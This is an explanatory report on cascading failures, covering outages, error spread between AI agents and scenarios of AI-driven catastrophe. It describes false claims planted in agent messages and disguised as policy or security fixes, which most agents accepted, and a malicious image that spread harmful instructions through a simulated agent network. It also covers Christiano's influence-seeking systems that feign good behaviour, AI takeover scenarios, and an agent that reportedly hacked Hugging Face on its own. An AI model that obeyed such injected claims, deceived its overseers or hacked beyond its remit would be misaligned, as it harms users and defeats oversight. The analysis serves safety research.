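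### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with no slack for pausing or improvising. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought that several small failures in a system with both properties will at some point combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

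Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California replied by studying organisations that seemed to be exceptions, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their staff rehearsed emergencies constantly, reported their own mistakes and checked one another's work. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing if they saw a danger. The researchers concluded that good organisation can keep hazardous systems very safe for long periods.

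Neither side can easily prove its case. Perrow did not say how often accidents must happen, so a long safe record cannot refute his theory. The other researchers chose organisations with good safety records, which might partly reflect luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan (1993) examined the files of the US nuclear weapons force, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found a disturbing number of near misses.

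The AWS outage fits Perrow's theory well because it began with an unlikely interaction between backups that were all working. The blackout and Knight's losses fit it less well. The Task Force said the blackout "could have been prevented", and trimming the trees would probably have been enough. Having a second technician check the servers could have prevented Knight's losses.

But the methods of highly reliable organisations depend on people having time to use them. FirstEnergy had years to trim its trees. The Task Force concluded that nobody could have stopped the cascade once the Sammis–Star line failed. In fast systems, people have to apply these methods beforehand or build them into equipment that acts as quickly as the failure spreads.

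### Seven outages in a week

Failures that happen close together can look like a cascade even when they are not one. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The aviation failure stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours.

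*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network repair that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused its outage. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

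There may be an indirect connection. AI tools have been finding security flaws in widely used software, and organisations have hurried to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after such repairs. If the rush to make repairs also contributed to other outages, the outages had a common cause, but one did not lead to the next.

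Chance could also produce such a week, depending on how common these outages are. If equally prominent outages happened independently at an average of two a week, a calendar week with seven or more would occur about every four years. At an average of one a week, it would occur about every 230 years. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count, and people pay more attention to small outages after a few large ones, so the cluster is weak evidence that failures are becoming more connected.

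## Do mistakes grow or shrink as AI agents pass work to one another?

An AI agent reads the work it receives, so it may correct a mistake, repeat it or make it worse. Researchers have observed all three. The outcome depends largely on which agents read one another's work and where someone checks it. In many experiments, researchers plant the first mistake, so the results can show how far a mistake spreads but not how often agents make one.

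### One agent over many steps

An agent that works alone also passes work to itself, because it reads the record of its earlier steps before it takes the next one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the plan and all the knowledge a task required, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models still failed when the tasks became long enough. One reason was "self-conditioning", in which a model was more likely to make a mistake when the record already contained its own mistakes.

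As a made-up example, suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong until its first mistake, and 3% wrong after that. Over 200 steps, it would make about four mistakes on average, rather than two if the rate stayed at 1%.

Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Letting models reason before they answered reduced it and also let them carry out much longer tasks in one go. Leading models now routinely reason this way, so the effect is probably weaker in today's best agents.

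Sinha and colleagues also argue that tests made of short tasks can hide progress. If every step has to work, an agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a 69-step task about half the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that length to 693 steps, but on a test of single steps, accuracy would rise only from 99% to 99.9%.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that avoids the problem of a long record by giving each step to a new agent. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models of the time, working alone, could usually solve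 the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed with more.

For each move, MAKER does the following:

1. It gives an agent the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words) or in the wrong format.
3. It collects more replies to the same question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
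4. It passes the winning position to the agent responsible for the next move.

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table uses this formula to work out the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Lead required (k) | One reply in 1,000 wrong | One in 100 wrong | One in 10 wrong |
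|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | 35% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | about 0 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% | about 0 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025 that does not reason at length, and required a lead of three. Their system got every move right.

This requires a modest amount of computation. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) valid replies, where k is the required lead and p is the chance that a reply is correct. At one error per thousand replies, the whole puzzle takes just over three million. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of success, a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of four instead of three.

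Splitting the task up keeps the cost down, because two replies count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and long replies seldom do. According to the same model, if one move in a hundred goes wrong, giving each agent a thousand moves instead of one would make the task more than 15,000 times as expensive.

Voting also works only if separate attempts rarely fail on the same step. When gpt-4.1-mini answered the same 10,000 steps twice, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few steps were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly with steps like these. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

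The method suits only some tasks. Somebody must know how to divide the task into small steps, and each agent must be able to work from a short description of the current state. At each step, agents must give the right answer more often than any single wrong one, and the system must be able to recognise when two answers are the same. Checking a long list of tax calculations might meet these conditions, but deciding whether to buy a company would not.

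The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions unusually well. A short ordinary program can solve it, and Meyerson and colleagues told every agent the correct strategy. If the strategy had been wrong, the agents would have followed it and approved one another's moves. Still, MAKER is strong evidence that errors need not build up just because a task is long. It uses voting to correct language models' errors, much as von Neumann's voters correct errors in unreliable circuits.

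### Do groups multiply errors 17 times?

Most groups of agents divide work more loosely than MAKER does. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, giving each group the same total number of steps as a single agent. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from September 2025.

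They report that "independent" groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and "centralized" groups by a factor of 4.4. In an independent group, a program joins the agents' answers together without comparing them. In a centralized group, one agent hands out the work and checks the results.

These figures measure the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The researchers estimated that work from the tokens the agents used. A 17-fold increase in failed tasks would have been impossible in most of the tests. On one set of tasks, single agents failed 43% of the time, and 17 times that would be over 700%. The independent groups actually failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

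The confusion is understandable because the paper's introduction describes the larger figure as the result of mistakes that "cascade to the final output". *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) later presented both figures alongside a formula for how much more likely a group is to fail than a single agent, but the figures measure something different.

The overall average also hides large differences between tasks. The table compares single agents with the best kind of group on four of the six sets.

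| Task | Single agent succeeds | Best group succeeds | Group's failure rate, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 0.57 |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 0.91 |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 0.96 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 1.5 |

Independent groups did worst at the Minecraft tasks, succeeding only 17% of the time, which is 1.9 times the single agent's failure rate.

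Financial analysis suited groups because several agents could look through news and company filings at once, but the Minecraft tasks needed a few steps in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary, and then used much of its allowance on messages.

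Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so single agents have probably passed that level on more of these tasks. Groups may still help with harder tasks, but adding agents is not a reliable way to reduce errors.

### A chain in which errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied mistakes that arose naturally as agents revised one another's answers. (A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact.) They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The models were GPT-5.3 (2026), DeepSeek-V3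 (2024) and LLaMA-3-70B (2024).

Each answer was split into separate claims and given a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on a comparison with verified facts and on a language model's judgement. The average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.41 to 0.35 in the two-agent chains.

Following individual claims gives a better idea of what happened. Between one agent and the next:

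- 35% of claims were false ones that the next agent corrected, and 19% became less wrong.
- 21% were false ones that stayed the same, and 7% got worse.
- The next agent deleted 11% and wrongly "corrected" 4%.
- The remaining 2% or so changed their meaning.

Deleting statements is an easy way to reduce hallucinations, but it seems to have removed some true ones too. Factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% over the three-agent chains.

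The fall in the hallucination score probably overstates how much the agents helped one another. The average score for all first answers equals GPT-5.3's overall average, and the average for all third answers equals LLaMA's. This suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went last. LLaMA might have scored better than GPT-5.3 even without seeing earlier answers.

A separate comparison of different orders helps to distinguish the two explanations. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it answered last. Reading the other models' answers therefore seems to have lowered its score by about a fifth, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than the fall of more than a third across the original chains.

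### What else goes wrong in a group?

Groups of agents can fail in ways other than passing a false statement from one agent to another. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues created the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts failures into 14 types. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the taxonomy covers 1,642 records of agents working in seven frameworks (software packages for building groups of agents).

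*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three broad categories of failure. Some failures come from the design of the system, such as an agent ignoring its assigned role or having no rule for when to stop. Others occur between agents, for example when one restarts the conversation, strays from the task or ignores what another told it. The third category is failed verification, where nobody checks the result or the check is wrong.

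An early analysis of about 200 records put 42% of failures in the first category, 37% in the second and 21% in the third, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages changed in later versions, so they are only a rough guide. They also describe failures that had already happened, so they cannot show how often groups fail.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy". This seems partly right. A better model should forget fewer instructions and notice more mistakes, but it won't help if the designers made no agent responsible for checking the final result.

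*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep some information private. Some of their failures have no equivalent in MAST, such as a group never discovering that one of its agents has the ability it needs.

### One false notice in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single mistake in groups of three or four agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They tested six popular frameworks. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents work in a chain. In CrewAI and LangGraph, they work through a coordinator, or hub. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read a shared conversation.

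In the first experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a mistake in one agent's standing instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks every agent eventually adopted the mistake, and in LangChain 89% did. Assigning an agent to review the work did not reliably stop the mistake from spreading.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because agents are supposed to trust their standing instructions and had no obvious reason to doubt the notice. In a second experiment, which is closer to a mistake made during work, Xie and colleagues put a false claim into an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the final result. When they worded the claim plainly, it did so in fewer than 12% of runs in nearly every setting. The exception was mathematics problems in MetaGPT, where it affected the result in 47% of runs.

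How the false claim was presented made a large difference. When the message described it as company policy or an urgent security fix, the claim succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where it succeeded in 32% to 52%. So the agents could reject a false claim, but they usually accepted one that seemed authoritative.

Xie and colleagues do not name the model their agents used, so it is hard to tell how a stronger one would compare. Their results are good evidence that small groups of agents can adopt a well-disguised falsehood. They are much weaker evidence that groups would adopt an honest mistake, which nobody has disguised, although an agent may state its own mistakes confidently.

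Repetition helps a falsehood to spread. In Xie and colleagues' mathematical model, each agent that holds a false claim has a probability β of passing it to a given reader in each round. If m agents that the reader listens to hold the claim, the reader adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)^m

β, the chance that one source persuades the reader, was estimated at 0.37 for groups where every agent reads every other agent. The estimate used a meaningless code word instead of a false claim. With β at 0.37, four sources would persuade the reader 84% of the time. This assumes the four are independent, although they may all have got the claim from the same agent.

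The model also predicts when a claim will start to spread by comparing the rate at which agents pass it on with the rate at which they drop it, much like the spread ratio of a cascade. This works poorly for a one-way chain. Because no message returns to an earlier agent, the predicted growth rate is always zero or less, yet a mistake can still pass from the first agent to the last, as it did in LangChain and MetaGPT.

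### When a wrong number becomes a conclusion

A mistake may become harder to recognise as agents build on it. Suppose an agent misreads a company's revenue of $480 million as $840 million. A second agent uses that figure to calculate growth, a third writes that sales have risen strongly, and a fourth recommends the shares. A reviewer could easily catch the original mistake by checking the revenue figure against the company's accounts, but the recommendation contains no figures to check.

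In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar measured this effect in a chain of four agents that analysed company finances. They planted 346 false statements at the first stage and used language models to look for them at each later stage. A false statement had a 25% chance of escaping detection at the first handover, 48% at the second and 89% at the third. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, recognised 72% of the planted statements at the first stage but only 51% at the fourth.

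In the end, 23.7% of the false statements reached the final output undetected. Multiplying the three escape rates gives only about 11%. Perhaps the actual rate was higher because a statement that escaped one check was more likely to escape the next.

The timing of checks mattered more than their number. Checking only the final output left 58.4% of mistakes in place, just 2.3 percentage points less than with no checks. Using the same tools at each handover left 16.2%.

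Stronger models are better checkers, but they too have more trouble at later stages. The best one that Singh and Pawar tested, a large Qwen3.5 model from 2026, found 87% of the false statements at the first stage. They did not measure its performance at the fourth stage directly, but they project that it would find only 60% to 65%.

### One agent misled, or all of them

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that compares groups of AI agents with and without a planted error. Its 1,500 questions cover seven subjects and three existing sets of questions that require facts from several documents. The main experiments used one of those three sets and tested six ways of organising a group, including chains, hubs, votes and debates. The agents were Qwen models of three sizes, one from 2024 and two from 2026.

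The researchers planted a factual error in either the material that all the agents read or only one agent's material. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six kinds of group, when every agent saw the error. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did.

The difference makes sense, because if only one agent receives false information, the others still have the original and can use it to correct the error. If all of them receive it, they can all fail for the same reason, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

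The largest model was the most accurate when there was no planted error, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points, depending on the group, when every agent saw one. Better models are therefore not necessarily harder to mislead. Extended reasoning might have helped the two newer Qwen models notice that something was wrong, but Yu and colleagues ran them without it.

How the group was organised also mattered. When every agent running the 2024 model received the error, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a group where all the agents exchanged messages. In a group that sent work back for revision, it fell only from 34% to 28%.

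Yu and colleagues also looked for better ways to trace a failure to its source. The agent whose work has changed most may only be passing on another agent's mistake. In tests where they disabled one agent, picking the agent with the largest change identified the disabled one 43% of the time. First subtracting the change that each agent had inherited from others raised this to 77%. Repairing agents chosen by this kind of method raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, compared with 32% for an undamaged group.

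### Chains, hubs and open discussion

No way of connecting agents is safest in every case, because each one exposes the group to a different kind of mistake.

| Arrangement | How a mistake spreads | Where a check helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | It passes from one agent to the next and may change form on the way. | At the first handover, while the mistake is still easy to recognise |
| Hub | The coordinator's mistakes reach everyone. A worker's mistakes spread only if the coordinator accepts them. | On everything the coordinator sends out |
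| Open discussion | Everyone reads it at once, and repetition makes it more convincing. | Before the message enters the shared conversation |

When Xie and colleagues planted a mistake in the coordinator, the infection rate (their term for how widely agents adopted it) was 100% in both hub frameworks. When they planted it in a worker, the rate was only 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. If each of LangGraph's four agents were equally likely to make the mistake, the average rate would be about 32%, and the coordinator would account for more than three-quarters of it. A company with a limited budget for checking should therefore spend most of it on the coordinator.

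Agreement among agents can be weaker evidence when they discuss a question than when they vote separately. In MAKER, agents never see one another's answers to the same question, so five matching votes are five pieces of evidence. In a discussion, later speakers have read the earlier answers, so five matching opinions may be one opinion repeated. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar contrast between MAKER's votes and debates, in which messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

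*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases of agents estimating probabilities. In one, criticism from the rest of the group suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, a chain of agents produced a confident estimate because later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are single cases, but they show that both discussion and division of labour can turn doubt into false confidence.

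A simple remedy is to have agents answer separately before they exchange messages. This keeps their answers somewhat independent, although agents that use similar models will still make many of the same errors.

A check must also be able to stop a message. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits each message into claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and returns false ones to the sender. The fastest version kept a planted falsehood out of the final result in 89% of runs, and the strictest in 94%. When the program could detect false claims but not block them, the falsehood stayed out in only 3% of runs, about the same as with no protection.

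Monitoring can also block too much. Two other monitoring methods kept the falsehood out in 76% and 79% of runs, but produced a usable result without it in only 16% and 11%. Another method, which asked agents to review their own messages before sending them, worked in only 32% of runs.

The better protection used more tokens for each safe result, about 21,000 in the fastest version and about 58,000 in the strictest, compared with about 13,000 when agents reviewed their own messages. Xie and colleagues had also built a collection of facts for the program to consult. A company whose agents work on new questions might have nothing as reliable.

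### Planted mistakes and natural ones

Experiments with planted mistakes don't measure how often agents make mistakes on their own. Suppose a chain like Singh and Pawar's makes one serious mistake of its own in every 50 reports, and that these mistakes survive as often as planted ones. About one report in 310 would then contain a surviving mistake with checks at each handover, compared with about one in 86 with a check only at the end. If a better model made a tenth as many mistakes, both rates would fall to a tenth, even if the checks got no better.

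Planted mistakes may spread more easily than natural ones, especially when researchers disguise them as official instructions. They may also spread less easily, because a planted falsehood can look out of place, whereas a natural mistake was plausible to the language model that made it and may be plausible to others.

The experiments with natural mistakes are more encouraging. MAKER removed all of them, Jamshidi and colleagues' chains reduced them somewhat, and the groups that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested ranged from nearly halving the failure rate to nearly doubling it. These results don't suggest that errors inevitably grow as agents pass work on. Most of the less encouraging results come from groups that received the same false information or did not check it early.

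These studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, or newer ones without extended reasoning. The best agents of late 2026 make fewer mistakes and can keep working for much longer, so accumulated errors are less of an obstacle than these studies suggest. It is less certain that they are better at questioning one another's output. Other agents also have good reason to rely on an agent that is usually right, which could make its rare mistakes harder to stop.

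### From wrong answers to harmful actions

Nearly all these experiments measured wrong answers, failed tasks or false statements in a document, and none gave agents control over real money, patients or machinery. A wrong answer does harm only if a person or another program acts on it, which gives someone another chance to notice the mistake.

When agents act directly, a mistake can do harm before a later agent corrects it. Suppose one agent reads an invoice for $1,200 as $12,000, a second pays it and a third checks the accounts. Even if the third agent corrects the mistake, the company has already overpaid by $10,800 and loses that money unless the supplier returns it. An experiment that measured only the accuracy of the final accounts would still count this as a success.

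The error rate that matters is therefore the rate when an agent acts. If the second of five agents sends the payments, the chain can be dangerous even if mistakes shrink at every handover. A chain that makes more mistakes may be quite safe if nothing happens until the last agent has finished and someone has checked the result. MAKER's method could work for actions too, if agents voted before each one, but only where separate agents can recognise the right action and usually agree on it.

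## Could the damage become a global catastrophe?

None of the accidents described so far came close to a global catastrophe. Most ended within hours or days, because systems elsewhere still worked and people knew how to fix the problem. An accident could become much worse if people everywhere depended on the failing systems, had no other way to do the work, and could not repair the damage as fast as it spread.

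Suppose a country has 20 regions, and each has enough repair crews to restore its own systems in 20 days. If one region fails, crews from all 20 can restore it in about a day. If all 20 fail together, no region can spare its crews, and each takes the full 20 days. Hospitals and waterworks with ten days of supplies would easily get through a one-region failure, but not a failure of all 20.

Repairs can also depend on the thing that has broken. Most large power stations need electricity from outside to start up, so grid operators keep a few that can start on their own. A country whose repair crews used AI agents to find faults would likewise need a backup that didn't depend on those agents, in case the agents themselves had failed.

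### Small errors with a short route to disaster

A few kinds of error could kill millions of people even if hardly anyone depended on the system that made them. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the example of AI agents running a laboratory experiment on dangerous pathogens. If the agents misunderstand one another about safety procedures, they might accidentally release a pathogen. The pathogen would then multiply on its own, so the error itself would not have to spread.

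Nuclear weapons are another example. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip made American warning displays show incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, found no sign of an attack, and stood the crews down. Although the chip controlled nothing itself, it fed information to people who controlled thousands of warheads. Separate evidence and a few minutes to check it prevented a disaster, and a faster automated response would have removed that protection.

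These seem to be the most direct routes from a small error to a global catastrophe. They are also relatively easy to block, because there are few such laboratories and weapons systems, and governments can require people to approve the dangerous steps.

### A shock that makes automated systems fail together

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagined a less direct route, which he called a correlated automation failure. By then, AI systems do much of the work of companies, police forces and governments. The breakdown goes roughly like this:

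1. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack disrupts normal life.
2. A few automated systems face conditions unlike those in their training, and go wrong.
3. Their failures make conditions stranger still for other systems, and more of them fail.
4. People panic, and the incentives that kept institutions working break down.

Christiano thought that people could hardly withstand this without a large and possibly expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines.

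A much milder case occurred in spring 2020, when shoppers' habits changed so suddenly that software for ordering stock and detecting fraud stopped working properly at many companies, as Will Douglas Heaven reported in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (2020). The failures had a common, worldwide cause, but staff noticed them and corrected the software by hand, and they did not set off a general breakdown.

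Christiano's story involves wrong goals as well as errors. He expected training to produce some systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so gains them more of it. In his account, these systems have no reason to cooperate once people can no longer recover from a breakdown. The July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the rival platform Hugging Face by itself is also closer to goal pursuit than to accumulated error.

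The scenario is less frightening without influence-seeking systems. Christiano wrote that the key difference from an ordinary accident is that powerful systems remain afterwards and people probably cannot get rid of them. After a breakdown caused only by errors, the survivors could switch off the faulty machines and start to rebuild.

People might still find rebuilding very hard. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that delegating work to AI could be like having 100 billion employees. People who wanted to reverse the change would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could also stop them. Only the second obstacle requires AI with goals of its own. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that companies may even automate understanding a field well enough to use AI in it. The people in charge would then not know enough to take over the work.

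### Harms that weaken society first

A catastrophe might also build up over many years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust. In the second case, society keeps functioning until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

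Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories design pathogens with AI. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

Whether such harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose AI does one unit of damage to a country's institutions each year, and the country repairs 10% of the accumulated damage. The total levels off at ten units. If a shock would cause collapse only when the total is 20 units or more, the country never reaches that level. But if the damage also weakens the institutions that make repairs, and the repair rate falls to 4%, the total rises towards 25 units and passes 20 after about 40 years.

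These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones. Kasirzadeh explicitly leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work, and the time axis on the paper's diagram has no units. The argument shows that a slow route to catastrophe is possible, but gives little idea of how likely it is.

Kasirzadeh's argument is also only partly about errors. It mentions software bugs that spread to dependent systems and AI models that build on one another's mistakes. But most of the harms in the 2040 story come from people who use AI to deceive, attack or spy on others, and components that work better would make some of those harms worse. Accidents may also be less likely to leave lasting damage, because people often improve a system after they notice an accident. Unnoticed errors are more worrying because nobody knows to fix them.

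### Larger, faster and denser networks

AI agents could make the networks that people depend on more fragile. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons. Agents are easy to copy, so networks will be larger. They act quickly, so effects will spread faster. And because one agent can do many kinds of work, each may have more connections than the person or program it replaces.

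To show how errors might build up, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, they tested the model on ten factual questions about the original article. It got about 96% right at first but less than 60% by the eighth rewrite, losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step.

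This test is harder than most real work because each rewrite started from the previous one, without access to the original. A humorous version may also leave out facts rather than get them wrong. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, where every agent could see the original question, hallucination scores fell instead. News that loses 40% of its facts is a real problem, but a far less serious one than a disaster that kills millions.

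Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a single malicious image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubled at every step, it would reach a million in 20 steps. But the researchers had designed the image to spread, and an accidental error would seldom be so contagious.

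Hammond and colleagues catalogue ways in which groups of agents can fail. They sort the failures mainly by the agents' objectives, into failures to coordinate, conflicts and unwanted collusion. Like Reid and colleagues, they warn that agents which work as intended separately may still cause serious harm together, but they do not estimate the probability of a global catastrophe.

### Extinction within 500 years?

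Landry makes the most extreme prediction, which is that AI able to maintain all its own hardware would cause extinction in under 500 years. It rests on substrate-needs convergence, the idea that selection favours components whose side effects suit machines instead of people. Ellen reports the estimate in *the convergent dynamic we missed* and gives four reasons for expecting the process to be so fast:

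- Machines could reuse functions that already exist, whereas the first living things had to start from nothing.
- Standard hardware lets code spread without much physical change.
- Factories can produce new hardware in days to months, while people take decades to grow up.
- The conditions that machines need are much further from the Earth's present state than the conditions people need, so machines would change the planet more.

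These are reasons to expect machines to change faster than living things. None of them leads to a figure of 500 years, and Ellen gives no calculation for it.

In the genetic model described earlier, a variant with a 1% advantage takes roughly 2,800 generations to make up half of a population of a trillion. That is about 230 years if machines replace their parts once a month. With a 0.1% advantage, it would take more than 2,000 years. So 500 years might be long enough for one trait to spread, but that depends on the size of the advantage, which nobody has measured. Even if the trait spread, it would kill people only if its side effects were deadly.

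Waste heat is one side effect that could become a global catastrophe. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power. Machines that used 600 times as much would warm the Earth's surface by about 7°C through their heat alone, enough to make parts of the tropics too hot to survive outdoors at times. Energy use would reach that level in 500 years if it grew by 1.3% a year, slower than in recent decades. Physics therefore doesn't rule out Landry's timescale.

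But people could detect this change with a thermometer centuries before it became catastrophic. Ellen accepts that an AI could measure and control temperature, but argues that the danger lies in countless subtler conditions that it could not. For the prediction to come true, at least one of these conditions would have to become deadly worldwide without people or machines finding the cause in time, and Ellen does not identify one that could.

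A commenter on Ellen's post suggested that a well-designed AI could put most of its hardware on uninhabited planets. Ellen again replied that this assumes an AI with good values, but Ellen has not shown that no such plan could work. *formalize the hashiness model of agi uncontainability* invited volunteers to help prove mathematically that nobody could contain such an AI, so the proof did not exist when the project began.

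The prediction also doesn't apply to today's AI, which relies on people to mine materials, build chips and repair power lines. If an accident killed most people, the machines would soon stop. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thought AI would more likely than not be able to sustain itself within ten years. Even if she is right, the 500-year figure is a guess and deserves much less weight than the observation that selection might favour harmful side effects.

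### Why recovery usually works

The best reason to doubt all these scenarios is that people respond to failures. When CrowdStrike's file crashed millions of computers, other kinds of computer kept working, staff repaired the crashed ones by hand, and the company changed how it released files. For a catastrophe to happen, all of these protections would have to fail in many countries at once.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) give a more general reason in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, there should be time to find weaknesses and add backups before whole societies depend on a new system. But they do not think society is prepared yet, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

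Institutions may also find it harder to learn from AI failures than from other failures. Regulators normally hold a company responsible when something goes wrong, which gives it a reason to prevent the next accident. That works if the company understood the risk and could control it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a model's developer knows its limitations but not how customers will use it, and those customers may not know the limitations, so neither fully understands the risk. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective, and that regulation should also cover the companies that supply the AI.

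Successful repairs can hide a growing danger. Christiano noted that if people become good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, so they would have no clear warning before one too large to stop.

In Imagining the Digital Future's *mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a contributor objects to a survey about resilience on the grounds that resilience is no help if nobody survives to recover. But the contributor is worried about AI that surpasses human intelligence, and the objection has much less force against accidents, where nothing is deliberately preventing people from recovering.

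### Can people still do the job?

In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on manually within about six hours. The same method would work after an accidental failure, as long as the equipment still has manual switches and the crews know how to use them.

Experiments with pilots suggest that some skills last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

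Doctors may lose skills quickly too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may explain part of the fall.

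Both results concern noticing and judging, which AI agents are likely to take over in many other jobs. A company could keep its manual controls and still lose the ability to use them sensibly. The loss may go unnoticed for years, because nobody needs the skill while the automation works. If 1,000 people can run a region's water supply without AI, and 5% of those remaining retire each year without being replaced, about 360 are left after 20 years and 130 after 40. If an emergency requires 300 people, the region loses its fallback after about 24 years, even if the water supply has never been interrupted.

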